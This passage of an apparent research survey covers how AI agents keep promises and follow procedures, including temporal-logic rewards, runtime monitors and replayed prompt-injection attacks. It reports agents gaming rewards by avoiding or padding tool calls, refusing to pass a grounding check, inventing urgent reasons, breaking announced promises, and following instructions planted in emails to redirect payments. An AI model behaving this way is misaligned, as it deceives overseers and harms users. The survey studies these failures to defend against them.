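| Final outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Hidden-state probe (last word of the step) | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini judging each step | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR without the bonus | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| PAIR with the bonus | 24.9% | 45.0% |

Without the bonus, PAIR did about as well as the language model judge, at a tiny fraction of the cost. On GTA, the differences among the best methods are smaller than the variation between training runs. This hidden-state probe did worse there than no step rewards, although the other two roughly matched the outcome-only reward.

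These experiments concern probes inside one small model, so they don't show that a language model reading a transcript has the same bias. But the line-to-line score necessarily has this bias, because it counts every correction as a contradiction.

### Keeping a promise until it falls due

Evaluators can spot some bad promises as soon as a model makes them. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. Tang, Shen and colleagues (*Empty Commitments*, 2026) tested models with 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Without tools or any information about when they would run, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies, either promising something impossible or claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%.

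When a reminder tool was available, a promise also counted as a failure if the model didn't call the tool in the same turn. Every model sometimes made this mistake. A snapshot evaluator can catch all these failures if it knows which tools the model has. Telling the open models when they would run nearly halved their failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

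If the promise is possible, the model has to act on it at the right moment, often in the middle of something else. Psychologists call this ability *prospective memory*. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested it in a simulated week with 80 steps and 81 deferred tasks, some of which changed along the way. The score balances missed tasks against actions at the wrong time:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong actions + missed tasks)

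The best result was 65.1%, about what an agent would score if it carried out 60 tasks on time, missed 21 and took 44 wrong actions. Methods that caught more of the due tasks often also caused more false alarms. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) has since set a new record by storing each intention as an explicit entry and using ordinary code to track its status.

Models usually remember what a user told them earlier, but they don't always bring it up when it matters. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations in which a user might mention putting a cello in a taxi's boot and much later write "I've arrived." Leading models answered direct questions, such as where the cello was, almost perfectly, even after 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of conversation. They were less reliable at warning the user without being asked. With its highest reasoning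 setting, GPT-5.2 gave the warning in 98% of short, simple cases, but in only 78% when the conversation was 40,000 tokens long and the user asked for something else in the same message. It also warned too often, correctly staying quiet in only 44% of short conversations where the danger had already passed.

A promise can also lapse because the person who received it no longer wants it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, simulated a workplace chat in which the assistant has promised one colleague to do something, such as book a room, once a condition holds. Only that colleague, or somebody the colleague or company policy has authorised, may cancel. Six models made several different mistakes:

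- With no cancellation at all, they dropped the promise in 8% to 64% of runs. Part of this came from one task that left out information the assistant needed.
- After the right person cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs. It often acknowledged the cancellation and then acted anyway a few turns later.
- After another colleague told the assistant not to bother, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs.

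A paragraph of policy about who may cancel a promise largely fixed the last problem in the larger models, but it did not fix the second problem in the smaller ones. A ledger in which the assistant recorded its own commitments and their status helped there, and it stopped the assistant from carrying out cancelled promises in four of the five models tested with it. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 49% to 83%. The ledger does the same job as the internal state of a reward machine. A later section covers monitors that check formal commitments with deadlines. Wei and colleagues wrote the original promises, so these results cover how well the models keep promises, not how well they decide when to make them.

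Models may also break a commitment because doing so benefits them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models one-round games in which each player announces an action and then privately chooses one. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually showed no awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements, and with only one round, a broken promise could not damage trust later. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about negotiations in which a model chooses its own promises and deals with the same person again.

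### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

The reward for a reply can take later turns into account. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue after the reply. It then scores each complete conversation against the user's goal:

reward for a reply = average score of (conversation so far + simulated continuation)

In the office, a simulated supplier might ask on Friday where the money is. Monday's promise would then earn a lower reward if the agent tended to forget its promises. But the simulation would have to run until Friday and the supplier would have to remember Monday's message, so this method depends on the kind of consistency that Abdulhai and colleagues tried to train. A later section discusses the case for approving each step without rewarding its later consequences.

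### Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation

A model's safety training can also become less reliable as a conversation grows, which a test of single messages would not reveal. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted him. It published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August. The next day a spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, that safeguards such as referrals to crisis helplines work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones.

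According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI was working to maintain safeguards throughout long conversations and across separate sessions. About a week after the August statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It also said that parental controls would follow within a month.

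OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That figure alone doesn't show whether reliability still falls as conversations get longer. To find out, a tester would have to send the same message early in some conversations and late in others.

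OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further updates that look for subtle or changing signs of risk over time. These updates address a different problem from fading safeguards, because a model whose safety training works equally well at every turn could still miss a danger if each message seems harmless on its own.

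## A language model agent trained on whether it followed the procedure

An agent that works through software tools leaves a log of its calls, and a program can check that log against a written procedure. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) begins with two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to the same question about a code repository. In the first run, the agent searches the repository and opens a file before it answers, while in the second it answers immediately from memory. An evaluator that compares only final answers gives both runs the same score. But if the repository has changed since the model was trained, an answer from memory may be wrong, and its wording would not reveal the error.

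### Rules about tool calls

The trace is a list of calls, each with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. AgentLTL is a version of LTL for finished traces, with added predicates about calls and quantifiers over the data in the trace. The repository agent has three rules:

- **Ordering:** Before(search, final_answer). The first search comes before the first final answer.
- **Call presence:** Called(read_file). The agent opens a file at some point.
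- **Grounding:** ∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ). Here ent(a) contains the file paths, function names and other identifiers in the answer a, and out(τ) contains those in the tool results of the trace τ. Every name in the answer must have appeared in some result.

The first run satisfies all three rules and the second breaks all three. The quantifier ∀ ("for all") lets one rule cover names the designer could not have listed in advance.

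These predicates don't always match the LTL patterns they resemble. Before(approve, pay) is false if either call is missing, so an office agent that gets approval and never pays would violate it, even though the run satisfies ¬pay U approve. Elkoussy and Perez give G(search → F cite) as the rule that a citation must follow every search. But under their formal definitions, Called(cite) is true at every position if a citation occurs anywhere in the trace. If the rule were written with Called, a run whose only citation came before the search would satisfy it. Their benchmark instead expresses order with predicates such as Before.

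### Scoring a run

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)

Suppose the three repository rules have weights 4, 3 and 1. The first run scores 1 and the second scores 0. A third run searches, opens no file, and names a function that no tool returned. It breaks the last two rules, so C = 1 − (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5. Unlike robustness, this score depends only on which rules the agent broke, not on how narrowly it broke them.

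For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez wrote twelve procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools do integer arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. A program carries out each procedure correctly, records the resulting "gold trace", and derives six layers of rules from it.

| Layer | What a rule checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent took the right branch and not the other | 2 |
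| Prompt arguments | Arguments stated in the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| Whole sequence | The calls follow the order of the gold trace | 4 |
| Pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
| Call counts | Each tool has the right number of calls | 3 |
| Exact arguments | All arguments are correct, including computed ones | 1 |

Equal weights made the score too sensitive to single arithmetic errors, because one error can break many rules. Suppose an agent makes five calls, each after the first using the previous call's result, and the procedure has one sequence rule and five exact-argument rules. If the agent gets the second call's argument wrong, the next three arguments will normally be wrong too. With equal weights the score is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33, although the agent called every tool in the right order. With the weights in the table it is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. In the benchmark, the layers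 for sequence, pairs and counts carry about 73% of the weight.

### Using the score as a reward

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with four billion parameters, on 300 examples of simplified procedures that mostly took three to seven calls. They used an algorithm called GRPO, which favours the better of several runs for the same prompt (here 16). The reward had three parts:

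R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25e^(−d)

A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how far the run departs from the gold trace. A wrong tool, an extra call or a missing call adds 1 to d, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. A run with C = 0.9, one wrong argument and a wrong answer in the right format would earn 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.15, or about 0.63. The model receives only this number for the whole run.

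| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedures with new numbers (83 tasks) | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| The same, some with extra calls at either end (100) | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Two procedures not used in training (39) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Training procedures with new tool names (39) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
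| Full benchmark (360) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

The headline gains of 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance come from the third row, where correct answers rose from 3 to 18. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls per run fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had often cycled through its tools without making progress.

The two new procedures were partly familiar to the model. One was a loop that stops at a target and the other was a series of branches, and the training set contained short loops and many branches in other combinations. Only one procedure in the full benchmark had no counterpart in training. It explores a graph with tools that never appeared in training, and accuracy on it rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Elkoussy and Perez consider this their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill, but it comes from a single procedure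 and a single trained model.

Training also failed on some procedures. The model never solved a benchmark procedure that combines nested loops with branches. On two of the training procedures, "filter, then process" and a six-call chain with two branches, accuracy rose from 0% to only about 6–7%, and compliance fell. The worst result was on another training procedure, a two-by-two nested loop, where correct answers dropped from 6 of 7 to 1 of 7 and compliance from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez say the untrained model had passed almost vacuously, with very short runs that never carried out the inner loop. It is hard to see how such runs could have produced the correct integer six times out of seven, or scored so well on rules about call counts and arguments.

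### What the model was rewarded for

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the temporal rules, because Elkoussy and Perez report no version trained on correct answers alone, or on answers and trace distance without the rules. All three parts of the reward also come from the same gold trace. A run that contains the whole gold sequence in order, with the right number of calls to each tool, can hardly differ from that trace, so the rules act much like a second measure of similarity to a single correct solution, which most real tasks don't have.

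Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat better evidence in *Lean4AgenticRL* that checking the process can help. They trained agents for software engineering and terminal work. The agent first writes a plan with several stages, and each stage gets formal conditions that should hold when it ends. Ordinary code checks some of these conditions and a language model judges the rest. In two short training runs with a nine-billion-parameter model, rewarding both outcomes and stages worked better throughout than rewarding outcomes alone. On software tasks, the agent rewarded only for outcomes improved for 15 steps but fell back to about its starting level by step 20.

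### When enforcement hurts

The same rules can also block calls before they take effect. Elkoussy and Perez tested this on seven larger models without training them. "Eventually" rules can't block anything, so the program checks them when the run ends. With *block-and-warn*, the program stops a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. With *soft-block*, repeating the call doesn't get it through, and three violations of the same rule end the run.

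| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Compliance, block-and-warn | Accuracy, no blocking | Accuracy, block-and-warn | Accuracy, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
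| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Accuracy fell for five of the seven in Elkoussy and Perez's own figures, although they write that block-and-warn also helps most models on accuracy. Average accuracy still rose by about two points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained so much. Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model.

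The strictness of the rules probably explains part of the damage. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the whole-sequence checks. Models sometimes send several calls at once that the gold trace lists one by one. With arithmetic tools that have no side effects, this is harmless unless one call needs another's result. Blocking can therefore interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Getting approval before paying does matter, because a payment has consequences. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that they can't yet predict when enforcement will help, and they warn that stopping an agent halfway through a real transaction can itself do harm.

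### Keeping the letter of a rule

Elkoussy and Perez tested the grounding rule separately, with 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 Python repositories. A strict prompt told three models to refuse unless they could answer from files they had opened. This raised the share of grounded answers for all three, but refusals made up 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded answers and 71% of Gemma-4-31B's. A refusal contains no names, so it automatically satisfies the rule that every name in the answer must have appeared in a tool result, just as a frozen video satisfies a rule about smooth motion.

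An answer can also be grounded but wrong, as were 48% of the answers that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave under the ordinary prompt. Typically the model had opened the file it named, but the function was somewhere else. Breaking the rule doesn't prove that the agent answered from memory. The test counted only opened files, so a correct path that the agent had seen only in a directory listing was ungrounded. One long answer failed although 53 of its 76 names were grounded.

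Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models fall back on memory when proper research takes more work. As evidence, they write that accuracy dropped from 52% to 24% as repositories became less popular, and so presumably rarer in the training data. But in their appendix the figures are reversed, with 52% for the least popular repositories and 24% for the most popular. If the appendix is correct, the pattern doesn't support the memory explanation. It doesn't rule it out either, because popular repositories also tend to be larger and harder to search.

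When a reward covers only part of a procedure, a model can quickly learn to exploit the gap. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a tool-use reward that gave a perfect score to runs with no calls, and the model learned never to use a tool. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes the opposite failure in a chemistry agent that was rewarded for making the required calls and not penalized for extra ones. The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, where the reference solutions needed 3.15 on average, and in 97% of runs it used up its allowance of calls without answering. AgentLTL's rules on call counts and its reward for the right answer both guard against these failures.

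Wang, Friedland and colleagues found a subtler version, in which their agent learned to satisfy the language model judge with pointless calls, such as printing text or repeating the same command. Penalizing these calls almost eliminated them. After 30 training steps, the agent trained with the penalty solved 56.0% of tasks on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 49.4% without it.

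A rule that checks a single trace can't fully settle whether the agent used what it read. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that make the expected calls while their reasoning doesn't depend on the results. Detecting this requires knowing what the agent would have done if the results had been different. In the paper's training method, the agent states after each search whether the results were helpful. The training program then replaces the evidence the agent cited with irrelevant text and measures the probability of "helpful" again. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent receives a reward of 0.6 for that step. With this and related rewards, a seven-billion-parameter agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the HotpotQA benchmark, compared with 61.7% for an agent that had the same search tools but was rewarded only for format and correct answers.

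### Who writes the formulas

A program could derive the benchmark's rules because the correct solution to every task was already available. When a company has only a written refund policy, somebody has to translate it into formal rules. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks in *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against formal policies. An audit still found that some rules were missing and others misrepresented the policy.

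Language models can write a first draft of a formula. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), over 90% of the formulas from leading models are grammatically correct, but far fewer capture the intended meaning. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model found 98.5% of the basic facts but got only 49 formulas right. One requirement was that the system "will" choose a navigation mode, which allows it some time, but GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula required an immediate choice. Ma, Wen and colleagues reached 88.4% accuracy by having a model break each requirement into a tree of nested parts and using ordinary code to assemble the formula.

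GPT-4o also mishandled the word "unless". The requirement was to average the readings of two sensors unless the system switches to one sensor or the satellite signal returns. The reference formula uses the strong "until" (U). Neither event has to happen, so the weak "until" (W) seems closer to the requirement. The human experts may have made a mistake here too.

Newer models do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. GPT 5.2 was right in 83% of attempts, Gemini 3 Pro in 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 75% and GPT 5-mini in 63%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what is possible. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), defining a basic fact badly (29) and writing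 a formula that can be true when the requirement is violated (23).

Short sentences about permission were harder than long lists of conditions. One requirement allowed a manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions, and only 17% of attempts got it right. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((automatic ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override_permitted)

where e and h are the exceptions. This grants permission in normal conditions but forbids nothing when e or h holds. The office rule invites the same mistake. If a model translates "payment is allowed after approval" as G(approve → payment_permitted), the formula doesn't restrict payments before approval at all.

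Specialised training and constraints help with some errors. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model to symbols that can legally come next, which raised accuracy by an average of 5.49% over earlier methods, and by 14.06% on kinds of text that the model had not trained on. But a legal formula can still have the wrong meaning. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a fine-tuned model translated "remains less than 0.3" into signal temporal logic using "eventually" instead of "always", so a signal that dipped below 0.3 for only a moment would pass.

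Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that models explain each formula in plain language, and that people who don't read temporal logic view it as a timeline. Another easy check is to run the formula on a few short traces whose verdicts are obvious. A trace that permits the override during one of the exceptions should fail, but GPT 5-mini's formula accepts it.

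## Monitors that check an agent's next action against its history

A filter for tool calls examines each call an agent is about to make and allows or blocks it. It might block transfers above a certain amount, or allow only approved tools. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe two banking runs that such a filter cannot distinguish because the final call has the same form in both. In each run, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history in one run, and in the other to an account number that appears only in an email, where an attacker planted it.

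A runtime monitor reads the trace as it grows, so it can check whether a payee has appeared in the account data before. It can also track duties the agent has taken on but not yet carried out, which a filter cannot find by looking only at the next call.

### A refund due within five actions

Suppose a shop's agent must issue every refund it promises within five actions, counting both messages and tool calls. With o for the order number, the rule is

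G(promise(o) → F≤5 refund(o))

The deadline makes this a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite moment. The monitor needs one countdown for each open promise. In the following run, the agent promises refunds for two orders, A and B.

| Action | What the agent does | Monitor's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promises a refund for A | A: 5 actions left |
| 2 | Looks up order A | A: 4 left |
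| 3 | Promises a refund for B | A: 3 left, B: 5 left |
| 4 | Issues the refund for B | A: 2 left |
| 5 | Writes to the customer about a delivery | A: 1 left |
| 6 | Proposes to close the case | Broken for good if the action goes ahead |

After the fifth action, the agent can keep the rule only by issuing a refund for A. A monitor that checks completed actions can report the breach after the sixth action. If the monitor instead checks each action before the agent takes it, it can stop the agent from closing the case, and the agent can then issue the refund in time.

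Each promise needs its own label, as with the office agent's bills. Without the order numbers, the refund for order B would also count as keeping the promise about order A.

Promises can also interact. Suppose the first message promises both refunds, and each refund takes one action. The agent then has to start by action 5. A monitor with a separate countdown for each refund would still allow any action at that point, because either refund alone could wait until action 6. To flag a bad action in time, the monitor has to check whether any continuation keeps both promises.

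Even if a monitor correctly blocks an action at the last moment, it may be too late to help. If the payment system is down at action 6, the agent cannot keep its promise. A reminder after action 2 would have left it four chances to try.

### What the rules can refer to

Three recent systems place a monitor between a language model agent and its tools: Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*), ContrAgent (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*), and MENTOR (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026, *MENTOR*).

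| System | Form of the rules | How it checks a call | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Conditions on other calls and on stored data | A logic solver tests the trace with the new call added | The model generates the call again |
| ContrAgent | Temporal formulas, split into assumptions and guarantees | An automaton for each contract | The system blocks the call |
| MENTOR | Temporal formulas, with separate limits on arguments | A game graph and a logic solver | The system blocks the call and suggests another |

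One of Agent-C's rules lets a shop agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up a customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C queries the shop's database. It uses a similar query to enforce the policy that refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, running without a guardrail, tried to refund a credit card purchase to PayPal even though its instructions contained this policy.

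Agent-C requires the trace to satisfy the rules after every call. This suits conditions that must already hold, but seems less suited to a promise, which is still unfulfilled when the agent makes it.

ContrAgent's contracts separate what the agent must do from what it may assume. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor attributes the problem to the environment instead of the agent. Each contract is built from simple tests, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether a result matches a pattern, or whether a count has passed a limit. One test checks the model's own messages, so a written promise can create an obligation.

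Xiao and colleagues give the example of the commitment pattern G(trigger → F response). After a trigger, the contract stays "active" as long as the session lasts, and the verdict becomes "fail" if the session ends without a response. The response needs a deadline for the same reason the office agent's promise to pay did.

MENTOR's rules come from a written manual. In its main example, an agent books a business trip under three of them. It must check the distance before any booking, it must not book flights for distances under 500 km, and it may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The first rule has the same form as the office payment rule:

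¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance

MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. An agent could obey all three rules by doing nothing, so the specification also requires a successful booking before the agent finishes.

### Unsafe calls and calls that make progress

When Agent-C's solver finds that a call would break a rule, the system goes back and has the model generate the call again, with a penalty on the rejected version. If it has access to the model's full token probabilities, it can regenerate a single argument. Commercial providers usually withhold those probabilities, so for their models Agent-C resamples the whole call. (Xiao and colleagues write that Agent-C relies on token-level control, which is true only of the first version.)

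ContrAgent blocks the first action that would permanently break an assumption or a guarantee. It also runs the same automata on recorded traces. For a safety property, the verdicts on the live run and the recorded trace match as long as the assumption holds throughout the run. But ContrAgent evaluates each contract on its own. If the two refund promises were separate contracts, both would still be "active" at action 5, and the system would let the agent waste its last spare action.

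MENTOR looks further ahead. It turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their outcomes. Each position in the game represents what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. From this, MENTOR works out two properties of each call:

- A call is **unsafe** if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable.
- A call is **progressing** if it brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.

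When the agent starts planning the trip from Toronto to Chicago, booking anything is unsafe. Finishing is also unsafe, because the agent still has to make a booking. Checking the distance counts as progressing. Once the check returns 700 km, booking a flight also counts as progressing, but finishing is still unsafe. After the booking is confirmed, finishing counts as progressing. Some calls, such as a second distance check for the same route, are neither unsafe nor progressing.

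MENTOR blocks unsafe calls, gives the agent the rule it would have broken, and suggests a call that would help. It allows the second distance check but adds a reminder of the open booking. For the refund rule, this approach would remind the agent after each delay and block another delay only if it would break the promise.

The arguments need a separate check because a call to book a business-class flight to Chicago can advance the booking but still break the rule about urgent reasons. The solver then looks for permitted values, and the agent receives a suggestion to book economy. The information about urgency comes from a separate language model, the labeller, which converts the user's request into structured facts before the agent makes its first call. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class.

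MENTOR can deliver its verdicts as text or intervene while the model writes a call. In the second method, a token that can only lead to an unsafe tool gets a probability of zero, and one that continues a progressing call gets a boost:

new weight = p + ηb

Here p is the token's original probability, η sets how strong the boost is, and b starts at 1 and grows with every step on which the agent doesn't make the progressing call. The system then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. The completed call still goes through the normal check, because two arguments that are acceptable separately can form an unsafe combination.

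### Effects on safety and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They measure "utility" as the share of tasks an agent completes without breaking policy.

| Model | Obeys policy, no guardrail | Obeys policy, Agent-C | Utility, no guardrail | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
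| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The agents also caused no harm when simulated customers tried to manipulate them. This perfect score would be expected, because the system never executes a call its rules forbid. The score measures compliance with the formal rules, so its value depends on how accurately they translate the written policy. The increase in utility is more informative, because a guardrail could easily have made the agents less useful.

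On the shop tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B had a utility of 25.5% without a guardrail. Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. Among the competing guardrails, AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, raised it to 37.4%, while DynaGuard, in which a language model judges compliance, lowered it to 9.6%.

Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent was competitive with language model judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks. Its delay per call was orders of magnitude lower, and it always gives the same verdict on the same trace.

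Anand and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would manage this on only 59% of tasks. Some results with text advice on MANTRA, a benchmark by the same four researchers, were:

| Set of tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
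|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are about five to eight points, so Haiku's three-point gain on retail could easily be chance. On another benchmark, AgentOrca, the small open model Llama 3.1 never succeeded five times in a row without help. With MENTOR's text advice, it did so on 76% of banking tasks and 85% of healthcare tasks.

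It is unclear whether text advice or changing token probabilities works better for weak models. On MANTRA, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on the advice, and changing its token probabilities worked better, raising its scores from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. On AgentOrca, scores with the same method were 43% and 59%, well below those with text advice.

Anand and colleagues attribute other guardrails' weaker results partly to a lack of guidance, since agents often repeated the same blocked call. This fits AgentLTL's results, in which the strictest blocking mode lowered every model's accuracy. But the three systems can't be ranked from these figures, because their tests used different tasks, models and measures of success.

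MENTOR also depends on how well two language models perform. The first, Claude Opus 5, translates the manual using three agents. One writes the rules, another invents labelled test traces, and a third settles disagreements. Compliance fell when weaker models translated the manual. The second model is the labeller, which cost at most about one US cent per test case. MENTOR acts only on tool calls, so Anand and colleagues exclude tasks that require the agent to talk to people. Checking a refund promise made in a message would therefore require something like ContrAgent's test of what the model has written.

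### Replaying recorded attacks

All these tests used rules for a particular shop, airline or office. Kekatos and colleagues tested how well a few general rules would work on recordings that other researchers had published, so they didn't need to run any agents. They converted the recordings into event logs and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can handle data and time limits.

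Their five obligations each require an approval before a certain kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- moving money;
- sending data out;
- operating or configuring a device.

The main recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails and other data an agent reads. The agent, GPT-4o, carried out the planted task in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs. The rules flagged 1,354 of these, or 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs, or 29.3%.

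Neither number measures how well a history-based rule works, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The condition "approved earlier" was never true, so the monitor flagged every action of a listed kind. A list of forbidden words applied to single calls would have flagged the same actions. In the banking tasks, where honest and malicious runs both move money, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. In the travel tasks, where few actions involve money or sending data, it flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

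Labelling errors also affected the results. The program recognised approvals by searching for word fragments, including "ack", so it mistook unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack for approvals. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed this and a similar error, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which would still be early enough to stop it if the monitor checks calls before they run. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%. Some of the early alarms may have been coincidental, because a rule that reacts to every email or payment can fire on a legitimate step of the user's own task and be counted as predicting the attack.

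### Rules that refer to data

Kekatos and colleagues then wrote two rules that did depend on the recorded history. The banking rule flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. The office-work rule flags an email only if the recipient has never appeared in a contact or participant field.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
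|---|---|---|
| Banking: any movement of money | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: only to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: only to unknown recipients | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The benign samples contain only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. Across recordings from all the models in AgentDojo, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs.

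The banking rule is still far from practical use. If one run in 100 were a successful attack, only about one alarm in 35 would be correct, compared with one in 56 under the general rule. Honest customers also pay new people, which can trigger false alarms. A bank could ask the customer to confirm each new payee, but the monitor would then need a record of the confirmation.

### What a trace has to record

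AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals because each run has only one user message, sent at the start, and users cannot approve an action before the agent proposes it. Better software for reading the logs would not find any. In STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from harmless-looking tool calls, users send several messages, but they clearly give permission before the harmful step in only three runs.

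For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, whose policy requires agents to ask before they change anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before such a change, so ordinary conversations can supply the history that these rules need. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so they could not use it to measure detection.

The attack recordings also lack timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test deadlines. One rule required consent within the 24 hours before a data export. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export 48 hours after consent. The logic can therefore express such a rule, but the test doesn't measure how often the rule would catch a real attack.

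They propose a record with twelve fields for every event:

- **When and in which session:** timestamp, session_id
- **Who did what:** actor, tool, action, object, recipient
- **Where the information came from:** source, trust_domain
- **Who allowed it:** approval_id
- **What changed:** state_before, state_after

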